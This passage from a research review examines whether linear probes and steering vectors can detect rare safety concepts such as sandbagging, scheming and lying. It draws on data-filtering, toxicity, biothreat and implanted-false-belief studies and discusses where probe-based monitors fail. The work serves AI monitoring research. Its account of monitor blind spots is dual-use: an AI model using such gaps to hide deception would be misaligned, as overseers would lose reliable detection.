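There are several problems with using the threshold of 1,000 to judge whether a given hazard appears often enough in the training text.

Merullo and colleagues did not show that frequency causes linearity. They say this would require retraining models on altered corpora, which was too expensive. Pairs of names that often appear together also tend to appear in more varied sentences and involve better-known subjects, and either of these could cause the linearity instead. Training models with text added or removed, as researchers have done with toxic text, is a better way to test for cause.

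Behaviours are also harder to count than facts. A search can look for "France" and "Paris" together, but sandbagging has no subject and object to search for. The method has trouble even with commonsense knowledge. When Merullo and colleagues added eight commonsense relations, the correlation between frequency and causality was only 0.42. One of the pairs was "researching history" and "historian", and they point out that a model can learn what a historian does from many texts in which those two phrases never appear together. Most of what a model learns about deception probably comes from similar texts, in which a character misleads someone but the word "deception" doesn't appear.

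A probe has a simpler task than a relational map. If activations have 4,096 numbers, the map's matrix W has almost 17 million, and the map has to pick out the right object from the model's entire vocabulary for any subject in the relation. A probe has 4,096 weights and a constant, and only has to separate examples with the concept from examples without it. A concept could therefore be far too rare for a good relational map and still be easy to detect. The results are less reassuring for steering vectors, because the causality score measures something close to steering, and it was low for many rare relations.

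If the pattern for facts holds more widely, probes and steering vectors would probably be less reliable for rarer concepts and in smaller models. The thresholds for facts don't give a usable cut-off for a probe.

### Harmfulness directions and word cues

In a 2026 study closer to safety concepts, Maruyama and Pace tracked directions for harmfulness through 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from the untrained network to the finished assistant. They used seven categories of harmful prompts: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each category and checkpoint, they computed the difference of means between 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones, and used it as both a probe and a steering vector.

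The probes had a very high AUROC on held-out prompts from the start, even in the untrained network. Maruyama and Pace attribute this to word cues. An untrained network gives each token its own random vector, and in thousands of dimensions these vectors are almost at right angles to one another. If the word "steal" appears in a fifth of the harmful prompts and in none of the harmless ones, the difference of means has a component along the vector for "steal", and the probe gives a higher score to any prompt that contains the word. A few dozen such words are enough to separate most of the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

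The researchers had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary to remove these cues. This lowered the AUROC at early checkpoints from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories. For violence and privacy, it stayed near the maximum even in the untrained network, so other cues must have remained.

A stricter test gave more believable results by comparing harmful prompts with harmless versions that kept the same sentence structure, such as a request for instructions with the dangerous part replaced. Probes on the untrained network now scored near chance, and the AUROC rose during training roughly as expected. But when the harmless versions were also paraphrased, high scores reappeared at early checkpoints. The paraphrasing had made the two groups differ in sentence form, and the probes could use that difference instead of harmfulness.

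Word cues are especially likely to inflate a probe's score when the hazard is rare, because rare hazards often have their own technical vocabulary. A probe for an obscure laboratory method could score almost perfectly against everyday requests just by detecting the names of reagents and instruments. One easy safeguard is to choose negative examples from legitimate work in the same field, so that both groups contain the same terms. Another is to train the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the model. If the trained model's probe does no better, its score is no evidence that the model has learned the concept.

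All seven categories followed nearly the same course. Their directions changed most at the same checkpoints, and the average activation for harmless prompts shifted at the same times. Maruyama and Pace conclude that the changes came from general reorganisations of the model's activations rather than from learning about one category at a time. If frequency played a strong role, rarer categories should have lagged behind. The shared timing is only limited evidence against such a role, because the study used just the seven most common categories in a dataset of harmful prompts and did not count how often any of them appears in OLMo's training text. A category can be common in a dataset built for safety work and rare in pretraining, or the reverse. Discrimination, violence and financial crime are all common news topics, so they may be common in pretraining too.

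### When steering starts to work

Maruyama and Pace also took directions from six checkpoints and added them to the finished assistant, which refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless requests. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made its replies incoherent, and scaling them down did not give reliable control. Small amounts of the directions from about step 100,000 onwards changed the refusal rate predictably without much loss of coherence. Pushing towards harmfulness made the assistant refuse far more often, sometimes almost always, but pushing away from it reduced refusals only modestly.

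Harmfulness may become steerable before step 100,000. The researchers steered the finished assistant, not the checkpoints from which the directions came. An early direction might have worked well in the early model, then stopped matching the activations as training rearranged them. Their probing results offer some evidence for this, since directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 separated harmful from harmless prompts throughout pretraining but got worse after the model was later trained as an assistant.

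*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by steering each checkpoint with a vector from the same checkpoint. The main model was CrystalCoder, with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers first trained every checkpoint briefly on dialogue so that it could follow instructions. They then computed steering vectors for six emotions from pairs of short scenarios, and had ChatGPT rate how strongly the steered replies expressed the intended emotion.

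Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later and the effects were weaker, with some results still inconclusive at the end of training. The model could express anger when prompted well before a steering vector could produce it so, as with the star names, the model's ability to use a concept did not match the success of a linear tool.

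She and colleagues did not count how often the emotions appear in the corpus, but frequency does not obviously explain the order, since sadness is a common subject in human writing. The ratings also somewhat favoured late checkpoints, because the fully trained chat model's steered replies defined a score of ten on the scale.

Together with the OLMo results, these dates suggest that concepts do not all become steerable at the same point in training. Edits based on linear maps worked for common facts 2% of the way through OLMo's training, while steering for anger did not work until two-thirds of the way through CrystalCoder's. The models, methods and tasks all differ. Replacing one instrument with another changes a single word, whereas making a reply angry changes its tone throughout. Many safety concepts, including deception, are more like anger in this respect.

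### The missing counts

The published counts closest to safety concepts are either too broad or unconnected to probes. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used a list of search terms to remove discussion of AI from a training corpus. The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the data for a later stage of training. It covered AI in general as well as hostile machines in fiction, such as HAL 9000, so the figures don't measure how often scheming or sandbagging appears. Those ideas could still be rare in a corpus where AI is a common topic.

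Other researchers have measured broad kinds of harmful text. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) reports on 3 million web pages from three large collections. In Common Crawl, the least filtered of them, 4.1% of pages contained toxic material, including 2.2% with sexual content and 0.82% on illegal activities. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a search for phrases from lists of harmful terms, such as "bomb attack" and "kidnap victim". Similar lists could be made for rarer concepts, but the published ones cover familiar crimes.

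In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) come closest to counting specific hazards. They built a searchable index of 8.6 trillion tokens from the training data of Apertus, an open Swiss language model, and searched it for 17 chemicals linked to weapons or explosives. About 2.96 million English documents contained at least one. Most matches were for well-known substances such as glycerine and nitric acid, usually in texts unrelated to weapons. The rarer terms that clearly belong to weapons chemistry also appeared in substantial numbers in other languages, so an English-only count would be too low. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues did not test whether probes work better for the more frequent chemicals.

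The training text of most commercial models is secret, so outsiders can't count how often a concept appears in it. Merullo and colleagues tried to work around this by training a statistical model to estimate a name's frequency from the quality of the linear maps it takes part in. For relations not used in training, the estimate for the object was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. When the statistical model was trained on OLMo and tested on GPT-J, its estimates were that close 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. When it was trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, the advantage was small (49% against 41%). Estimates of how often two names co-occur were barely better than guessing the average. Individual errors could be enormous, as with the constellation Boötes, which was estimated to occur almost a million times but actually occurred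 2,817 times. The method is too rough for deciding whether a safety concept is rare, and it works only for concepts that take part in a relation of this kind.

### How to make a count

A useful study would use a model with an open training corpus and public checkpoints, such as OLMo 3. It would need several dozen concepts whose frequencies span a factor of a thousand or more, from common ones like lying and theft to rare ones like sandbagging and particular laboratory methods. With only a handful of concepts, any trend could come from differences other than frequency.

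Searching for a word can overcount or undercount a concept. "Sandbagging" can also refer to flood defences or to a card player hiding a strong hand, and schemers are common in novels. A report may also describe a model that deliberately fails a test without using the words "sandbagging" or "scheming". *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) measured the problem for people, places and organisations in Wikipedia. In searches for names as strings of text, as few as 27% of the results were about the right entity. The figure was over 97% when the searches used labels linking every mention in the corpus to its entity, including indirect mentions such as "the team". The labels also record the training step at which a model saw each mention, so the counts can be matched to checkpoints.

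Most unusual deceptive strategies have no encyclopedia entry, so researchers would have to build something similar themselves. They could search for a long list of phrases and check a random sample of the results by hand. If a search returns 50,000 documents and 60 of the 400 sampled are relevant, they would estimate that 7,500 of the documents are relevant.

That still leaves out relevant documents that the search missed. Reading random pages would find few of them, because a concept found on one page in a million would turn up only about three times in 3 million pages. A better way to estimate the total is to run two different searches, such as one by phrase and one by similarity of meaning, and see how much their results overlap. If one search finds 1,000 relevant documents, the other finds 800, and 400 are in both, then the first search found half of what the second did. If it also found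 half of all relevant documents, the total is about 2,000. This is probably an underestimate, since documents with standard wording are easy for both searches to find.

The researchers would also have to decide what to count. A news story that mentions sandbagging, a short story that depicts it and a technical paper that explains how to do it could each affect the model differently. Gottesman and colleagues found that models learn facts better from text that names the entities explicitly, which is a reason to count explicit and indirect mentions separately. Duplicates also need to be counted separately, because they expose the model to a concept more often without adding new ways of describing it. About 68% of documents in the high-quality European-language part of the Apertus index were duplicates.

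Every concept would then need the same measurements on the model. Each probe should have the same number of labelled examples, or the effect of having few labels would look like an effect of low pretraining frequency. The negative examples should come from the same field as the positive ones, and an untrained copy of the model should provide the baseline for word cues. Counting more common, related concepts would also help. If a probe for sandbagging improves during training only as fast as a probe for lying, the model may just be getting better at representing lies.

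## Training models with text added or removed

Merullo and colleagues could not show that frequency causes linear structure. A more direct test is to train several versions of a model, changing only the amount of training text on one subject. Each version needs its own training run, so researchers have tried this for only a few subjects, mainly toxic language, medicine, biological threats and AI itself. Adding toxic text made toxicity slightly easier to detect with a probe and, on one of two tests, much easier to steer. Removing medical text hardly affected probes for medicine as a whole, but it weakened probes for distinctions within medicine.

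### A rare pattern in a toy transformer

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) began with a transformer whose residual stream had only four dimensions. Its training data came from three cyclic Markov chains, which pick each symbol based on the one before it. The chains shared four symbols, and each could produce four distinct sequences. They treated each of the 12 sequences as a feature, so the features had to share the four dimensions (superposition). They then cut the amount of data from one chain, trained ten networks on each mixture, and took each feature's direction from the weights of a linear probe.

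When the chain supplied little data, its features were more entangled than the others. As its data increased, their entanglement fell steeply toward the other features' average of about 0.8. That average is far above the Welch bound of 0.43, so even the common features were much closer together than geometry requires.

The result agrees with those from the simpler toy networks, in which common features crowded a rare one. The cause is still unclear. Adding data from the chain raised both the chain's share of the text and the number of examples the network was trained on, so either competition between features or under-training would produce the same curve.

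### Adding toxic text to a larger model

For their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on C4, a collection of web pages filtered to remove offensive material, and added posts from the forum 4chan. They varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of 5% and trained two models on each mixture.

The researchers trained a separate probe on the output of every attention head, a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. The probes had to classify 8,960 human-rated texts from ToxiGen, a dataset of harmless and hateful statements about groups of people. Average accuracy was higher with 25% 4chan text than with none, but only by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The difference was clearer among the heads whose probes were most accurate, and these heads matter most for steering.

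The interval probably understates the uncertainty because it comes from comparing many heads in two models, and heads in the same model are not independent. Li and colleagues also conclude that toxicity became less entangled in the larger models, but they measured entanglement only in the toy network. A probe can become more accurate because the signal gets stronger, even if its direction overlaps with others as much as before.

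To steer the models away from toxicity, the researchers shifted the outputs of the 30 most accurate heads at three strengths. The models then continued prompts from ToxiGen and from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic continuations. An automated rating tool scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. Steering can damage a model's general ability, so the researchers also measured the loss (lower is better) on ordinary web text.

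| 4chan share | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

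Medium and strong steering damaged the model trained with 4chan text more than the clean model, so a fair comparison uses rows with similar loss. On ToxiGen, medium steering reduced the 10% model's toxicity to 8.19 at a loss of 2.85, while strong steering reduced the clean model's to only 19.82 at a loss of 2.88. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the same rows give 14.28 for the 10% model and 13.33 for the clean model, so the 10% model has no advantage there. Its toxicity fell further on those prompts because it started at 46.08 instead of 31.15. Li and colleagues had used ToxiGen texts to find the accurate heads, so part of the advantage on ToxiGen may be specific to that dataset.

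Steering worked best in models trained on about 10% 4chan text. Above that share, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the clean model. But when the researchers asked the models directly whether a text was toxic, the answers kept improving as the share of 4chan text rose. The best amount of such text for a monitor may therefore differ from the best amount for steering.

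The benefit extended beyond steering. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, reduced toxicity on ToxiGen to 27.45 in the 10% model and to 38.86 in the clean one. A written instruction to avoid toxic content also worked better on the 10% model. These results suggest that the 10% model had become generally better at telling toxic text from other text, not just that one direction had become easier to use.

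Li and colleagues added 4chan posts without removing any C4 text, so the models with more toxic text also trained on more text overall, ranging from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They compared models at equal token counts on a general knowledge test, where scores stayed between 31.2% and 32.8%, but not on probing or steering. Extra training could explain part of the gain, but not all of it, because steering got worse above 10% 4chan text while the number of tokens kept rising.

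The experiment also covers frequencies far above those of most rare safety concepts. A 10% share is about 2 billion tokens of 4chan posts, and even C4 contains some toxic text. The experiment therefore compares an uncommon concept with a very common one, and a concept that appears in a few hundred documents could behave differently.

### Removing medical text

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from training data. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they had the resources to train were too small to show dangerous abilities. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

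Rathi and Radford compared three filters. Document filtering removed every document that a classifier labeled medical. Loss masking left medical words in the text but did not train the model to predict them. Token removal replaced those words with a placeholder, so they never appeared in the model's input.

All three filters reduced medical ability, and token removal reduced it most. After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. When the model trained with loss masking was asked how adults get botulism, its answer listed bullying and social media as causes. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but their scores in unrelated subjects hardly changed.

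A linear probe could still tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in a filtered model as in an unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford trained these probes on about 2 million labelled tokens and used the best layer of each model. Token filtering made the probes somewhat worse in small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

The researchers also trained probes to make a distinction within medicine, between neurology and infectious disease papers from medRxiv, an online archive of medical papers. These probes, however, did much worse in models trained with token filtering than in unfiltered models. Document filtering did not have this effect, probably because it leaves so many medical words behind. About 77% of the pages in the corpus contained at least one medical token, but the document filter removed only 18% of pages.

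Rathi and Radford tested neurology against infectious disease only on their 61-million-parameter models. The gap for medicine as a whole closed as the models got larger, so the gap within medicine might close too.

They also tested whether a developer could still control a model's behaviour on the missing subject. They trained the 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer general requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of general requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model learned little of the difference between the two kinds of request and refused general requests almost as often as health questions.

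### Familiar words and unfamiliar subjects

Models trained on little toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity, but models trained on almost no medical text still recognised medicine. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models were really separating tokens they had trained on from tokens they had not. A word like "catheter" seldom appears outside medicine, so removing medical text leaves a model with almost no training on it. Toxic text mostly consists of words that also appear in harmless text, so unfamiliarity does little to help detect it.

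After medical text is filtered out of a model's training data, a probe that detects medicine can still work while a probe that distinguishes branches of medicine fails. Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers. In an unfiltered model, the first records medical content and the second records the branch of medicine. Neurology papers average (5, 2), infectious disease papers (5, −2) and other text (1, 0). In a filtered model, the first number might instead record how unfamiliar the text is, with averages of (5, 0.1), (5, −0.1) and (1, 0). A probe that reads the first number detects medicine equally well in both models. But the two branches differ by 4 on the second number in the unfiltered model and by only 0.2 in the filtered one, a difference that ordinary variation between texts could easily hide.

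If this explanation is right, the probe on the filtered model would respond to any subject missing from the training text, not just medicine. Rathi and Radford's test could not reveal this because its non-medical examples came from subjects the filter had left in the corpus, such as physics, chemistry, literature and philosophy. A better test would filter out two unrelated subjects and check whether a probe trained to detect one also responds to the other.

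The same explanation would account for the refusal results. Token removal creates a sharp boundary between familiar and unfamiliar words, which a model can use to decide when to refuse. Document filtering leaves medical words only partly learned, so the boundary is less clear, even though the model retains more of the distinctions within medicine.

Some safety concepts resemble medicine in this respect and others resemble toxicity. A probe could probably flag texts about an obscure laboratory method by their technical vocabulary, even if the model had learned almost nothing about the method. Texts about deliberately failing a test, however, use ordinary words such as "test", "answer" and "score". The toxicity experiment is therefore the better guide to deceptive strategies. In that experiment, the effect on probes was small, and the effect on steering was larger but less consistent.

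### Filtering biothreat knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about biological threats, a subject closer to the safety concepts at issue. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to these threats. Their stronger filter removed 8% to 10% of documents. Filtering did not measurably reduce general ability, but the filtered models performed at chance on questions about dual-use biology when they had to rate each possible answer separately. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, over ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand.

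O'Brien and colleagues did not report training probes on these models, and they left what ignorance looks like inside a model to later research. The closest they came to testing steering was an attack that changed activations at five layers. They optimised the changes to make the model answer 32 biology questions correctly, then tested it on other questions. The attack raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions but did not help when the models rated each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests from the attack. Always choosing the longest answer, for example, was right 46% of the time on the original version of the test. If this explanation is right, the attack did not recover the missing knowledge, which we would expect if filtering had kept that knowledge out of the models.

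However, filtering does not always remove all the relevant information from a model's activations. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports a test of Evo2-7B, a model of genetic sequences trained on filtered data. A linear probe fitted to 37 examples could predict how deadly a virus was from the model's activations. It did 77% better than the best probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general language model. This shows that Evo2-7B contains more usable information about virulence than Llama does, but measuring how much the filtering removed would require a comparison with an unfiltered Evo2-7B.

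The filtered language models could also use dangerous knowledge supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included the abstract of a relevant paper, the models answered questions about it well. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore still help with a dangerous task, which is a reason to monitor it.

### Adding text about AI and labels for harm

Tests on toxicity and medicine provide little direct evidence about scheming or sandbagging. Tice and colleagues came closer by varying how much text about AI was in a model's training data. They compared a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text with one trained on text with most discussion of AI removed. They also trained two models on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total and showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Each model then had to choose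 between an aligned and a misaligned action in a set of scenarios.

The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the filtered model. Adding stories about misbehaving AI raised the rate to 51%, and adding stories about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. But after all the models received the same assistant training, the one trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the effect Li and colleagues described, in which more examples of bad behaviour make that behaviour easier to suppress in later training.

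This evidence is about behaviour, so it supports a claim about representations only indirectly. Tice and colleagues released the models partly so that others could probe and steer them. It would be useful to train the same sandbagging probe on each of the four models, using the same transcripts and number of labels. Fixed transcripts matter because the models behave differently, so a probe trained on each model's own replies might pick up differences in style.

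Labels in the training text may matter as much as its quantity. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The researchers rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers, or turned them into requests followed by refusals. In one version, they also inserted a special tag at random places in harmful text. They introduced this material from the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never, and trained the models only on safe text until then.

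Linear probes on the last layer separated safe from harmful web text slightly better the earlier this material was introduced in training. The improvement was much clearer with the tags. To predict where a tag might appear, a model has to estimate whether the text is harmful, and a probe can then read that estimate. A developer might therefore be able to strengthen a rare concept's representation by labelling existing examples rather than adding many more. Sam and colleagues did not test this for a rare concept. In their experiment, starting earlier also meant training on more of the rewritten text, so the effects of timing and quantity can't be separated.

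The base model trained only on safe text was the most likely to comply with harmful prompts under ordinary sampling.

### Implanting new facts

Researchers can also add knowledge to a finished model, which takes much less compute than training one from scratch. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 synthetic documents that supported a false claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They did this for each of 24 claims, ranging from plausible news events to absurdities such as a different law of gravity. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

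The researchers trained linear probes for truth on general knowledge questions, then applied them to the implanted claims. Except on the most absurd claims, the probes usually classified the false version as true and the real fact as false. The same direction that separated familiar truths from falsehoods also applied to claims the model had just learned.

That is encouraging for rare concepts that are new instances of common ones. For example, a lie about an obscure chemical might still activate the general representation of lying. But the experiment imitates rarity poorly, because it used 40,000 documents about one claim, far more than an obscure laboratory method would normally receive. It also shows that truth probes, which detect what a model treats as true, won't expose a falsehood that training has taught the model to accept.

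A high probe score also did not mean that the model held the claim firmly. Slocum and colleagues got similar results by stating the false claim in a prompt, but the model often dropped the claim when another model argued against it. It mostly kept claims it had learned from synthetic documents when they were challenged in the same way.

In a harder test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in an 8-billion-parameter model and added 20 topics they had not implanted. They trained each probe to pick out the false claims using 59 of the 60 topics, then tested it on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the false claims but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about slightly earlier events. Claims that conflicted with little or nothing in the original training data were therefore the hardest to tell from genuine knowledge.

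Even the successful probes may not have detected falsehood. Slocum and colleagues examined one with a sparse autoencoder and found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The probe may have picked up that style, much as probes on untrained networks can pick up vocabulary.

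O'Brien and colleagues had less success with synthetic documents. They rewrote papers on biological threats to contain false information and mixed them into the last stage of training, hoping to suppress dangerous knowledge further. Instead, the filtered models' scores on the biology test often rose. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the documents made the models more attuned to biology in general, which helped them exploit cues in the questions.

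### The trade-off between filtering and monitoring

Removing text about a danger can remove a model's ability to cause harm, but it may also remove the distinctions that a monitor needs. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, token filtering suppressed medical ability far more than document filtering did, but it also made neurology harder to tell from infectious disease, a distinction that document filtering preserved.

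If a model knows nothing about a dangerous method and has no way to find out, a missed alarm does little harm. The risk comes when the model gets the information from outside, as it did from the abstracts O'Brien and colleagues supplied. The model can then work with the method, while a probe may detect little more than an unfamiliar kind of biology. Suppose 1,000 conversations concern the filtered field and five of them involve something dangerous. A probe that flags the whole field catches all five but also flags 995 harmless conversations. The text in the prompt might give the model enough information to represent the difference between dangerous and harmless conversations within the field, but neither of these filtering studies tested this.

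O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking can stop a filtered model from using such information, but it failed when they combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt. Circuit breaking trains the model to move its activations for harmful text away from their original values, to try to erase any linear trace of the harmful content. This creates the same conflict, because a probe trained on the original activations would probably stop working. The altered activations might themselves be easy to recognise, though.

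The case for filtering is weaker when the danger is a behaviour rather than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues argue that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. But toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests can emerge from ordinary text, so filtering might weaken the model's representation of a behaviour without preventing it. The evidence for this is mixed, since Tice and colleagues' filter did reduce misaligned choices, and the model Li and colleagues trained without 4chan text was less toxic before steering than those trained with a moderate amount of it.

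One way to avoid the conflict for hazardous knowledge is to monitor the filtered model with a second, unfiltered one. The second model would process the same conversation, and the probe would use its activations. Users would have no direct access to the unfiltered model, so its dangerous knowledge would be harder to misuse. The drawback is that running two models takes more compute. This approach is also much less useful for detecting deception, because the second model receives only the text, and the evidence of an intention to deceive may exist only in the first model's activations.

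Another option is to keep some text on the subject but remove the parts that give practical help. This could work if a model needs less text to form a representation that a probe can detect than to learn the dangerous method. For example, a few thousand general documents might be enough for a usable probe but far too few to teach the method. If the model learns the method first, no amount of filtering would remove the ability and keep a usable representation.

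Researchers could train models with different amounts of text on one harmless but obscure subject, from a hundred documents to a million. They would replace any documents they left out with other text of the same length, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. At each amount, they would test whether the model can do tasks in the subject, whether a probe can detect the subject, and whether a probe can distinguish two topics within it. They would need more than one training run per amount, because with only one, differences as small as those between Li and colleagues' toxicity probes could be due to chance.

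## Whether rare concepts are represented nonlinearly

A linear probe may fail on a rare concept because the model encodes the concept weakly, or because the concept can't be detected from a weighted sum of the activation's components. More labelled examples can help when the signal is linear but weak. A nonlinear code requires a different kind of probe, and there may be no single steering vector for it. Researchers have found a few concepts that neural networks don't represent as a single direction, but the best-known example is the days of the week, which are common in text.

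### Mismatches and conjunctions

A model lies if it believes a claim and denies it, or disbelieves a claim and asserts it. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, x₁ for belief and x₂ for assertion, each either 1 or −1. Honest statements are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and lies are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This is the same exclusive-or (XOR) pattern as in the earlier example of a nonlinear concept, and the difference of means is again zero.

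Before adding the constant b, a linear probe gives the two honest statements the scores w₁ + w₂ and −(w₁ + w₂), and the two lies w₁ − w₂ and −(w₁ − w₂). Both pairs are symmetric around zero, so the AUROC is 0.5 for any choice of weights. A linear probe can still reach 75% accuracy on an XOR concept while having learned very little. For example, the score x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive only at (1, 1), so it classifies three of the four points correctly.

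A network with two hidden units solves the problem:

score = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 1

The score is 1 for both honest statements and −1 for both lies.

A conjunction is much easier to detect with a linear probe, and the model needs no separate direction for it. If the concept is present only when both numbers are positive, the score x₁ + x₂ − 1 is 1 at (1, 1) and −1 or lower everywhere else. The difference of means is (4/3, 4/3), which points in the same direction as the score's weights, (1, 1), so a difference-of-means probe works too.

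Many rare strategies, such as deliberately failing a safety test, combine common features. If a model represents each feature linearly, a probe can add up the signals and detect the strategy, even if it never appeared in the training text. Zhang and McCoy offer some support for this. Their probes for the subject and object of a sentence reused the same vectors for words such as "chef", and their scheme extended to pairings of words and roles that they had left out when fitting it.

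Such a probe also gives high scores to texts that contain most of the parts but not all of them. Suppose each of the three parts adds 1 to the score, the alarm threshold is 2.5, and random variation in the score has a standard deviation of 0.25. About 2% of texts with only two parts will then trigger the alarm. If these texts are 1,000 times as common as texts with all three, there will be about 23 false alarms for each real case.

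### XORs that a model has already computed

Linear probes for lying often work reasonably well. They could not do so if the activations contained only belief and assertion as separate numbers, because a linear probe cannot compute whether the two differ. The model's own layers are nonlinear, so they can compute the mismatch and store it along a new direction.

Models seem to linearly represent even combinations of features that have no obvious use. The LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* describes tests in which LLaMA-2-13B read statements about cities. Each statement began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". Linear probes could detect the XOR of the speaker and the negation almost perfectly. In a copy of the model with shuffled weights, they did no better than the 75% accuracy that a linear probe can reach when the XOR is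 not linearly represented.

One commenter suggested that interference produces these XORs. If a model computes one feature slightly differently when another is present, a probe can detect the difference. The effect may not be universal. Another commenter tested a different model on the XOR of the speaker and the sentiment of a product review. Probes for speaker and sentiment were over 90% accurate, but the probe for their XOR reached only 75%.

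Such a trace can be linear but weak. Suppose the model adds a third number, 0.1·x₁·x₂, to the belief and assertion example. The average of this number differs by 0.2 between honest statements and lies, so a linear probe can use it. If each of the three numbers also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2, the third number gives an AUROC of only about 0.76, while the small network, which uses the first two numbers, is still almost perfect. A nonlinear probe can therefore beat a linear one by a wide margin even when the concept has a direction.

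The trace can also make a linear probe less reliable on new data. If the model asserts the claim in every training example for a belief probe, x₂ is always 1 and the third number rises and falls with belief, so the probe gives it some weight. When the model denies a claim, the third number changes sign and pushes the probe toward the wrong answer. The harm is negligible with a trace of 0.1, but if the trace were as strong as belief itself, the two would cancel and the probe would do no better than chance.

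### Comparing linear and nonlinear probes

The usual test for a nonlinear code is to train a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same activations and labels, then compare them on examples neither has seen. A larger probe may score higher only because it can memorise more. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on two tasks using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The first task was to identify parts of speech. The second was a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

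| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The nonlinear probes did no better on the real task, so these results show no sign of a nonlinear representation. On a harder task, linking each word to the word it depends on grammatically, a network with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and a simpler probe scored 89.0%. But the network scored 93.0% on the random version of the task, so its advantage may come from memorisation.

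*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when a probe has low selectivity, we can't tell whether it relied on the concept or on accidental features of the examples. Low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that the concept is missing.

The control has to test for the particular shortcut a probe could take. If each example got its own random label, nothing the probe memorised would carry over to the test set, so even a probe that memorises easily would score at chance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that could exploit an activation's position in a chain of reasoning. One control gave all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and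 0.263 for the other. For a rare hazard, a similar control could assign a random label to each topic or prompt template.

Even with good controls, researchers need to rule out other explanations for a gap between linear and nonlinear probes before concluding that a concept is represented nonlinearly. The linear probe may have too few labels, the concept may be represented linearly at another layer, or the researchers may have probed for the wrong concept, as in the Othello experiments.

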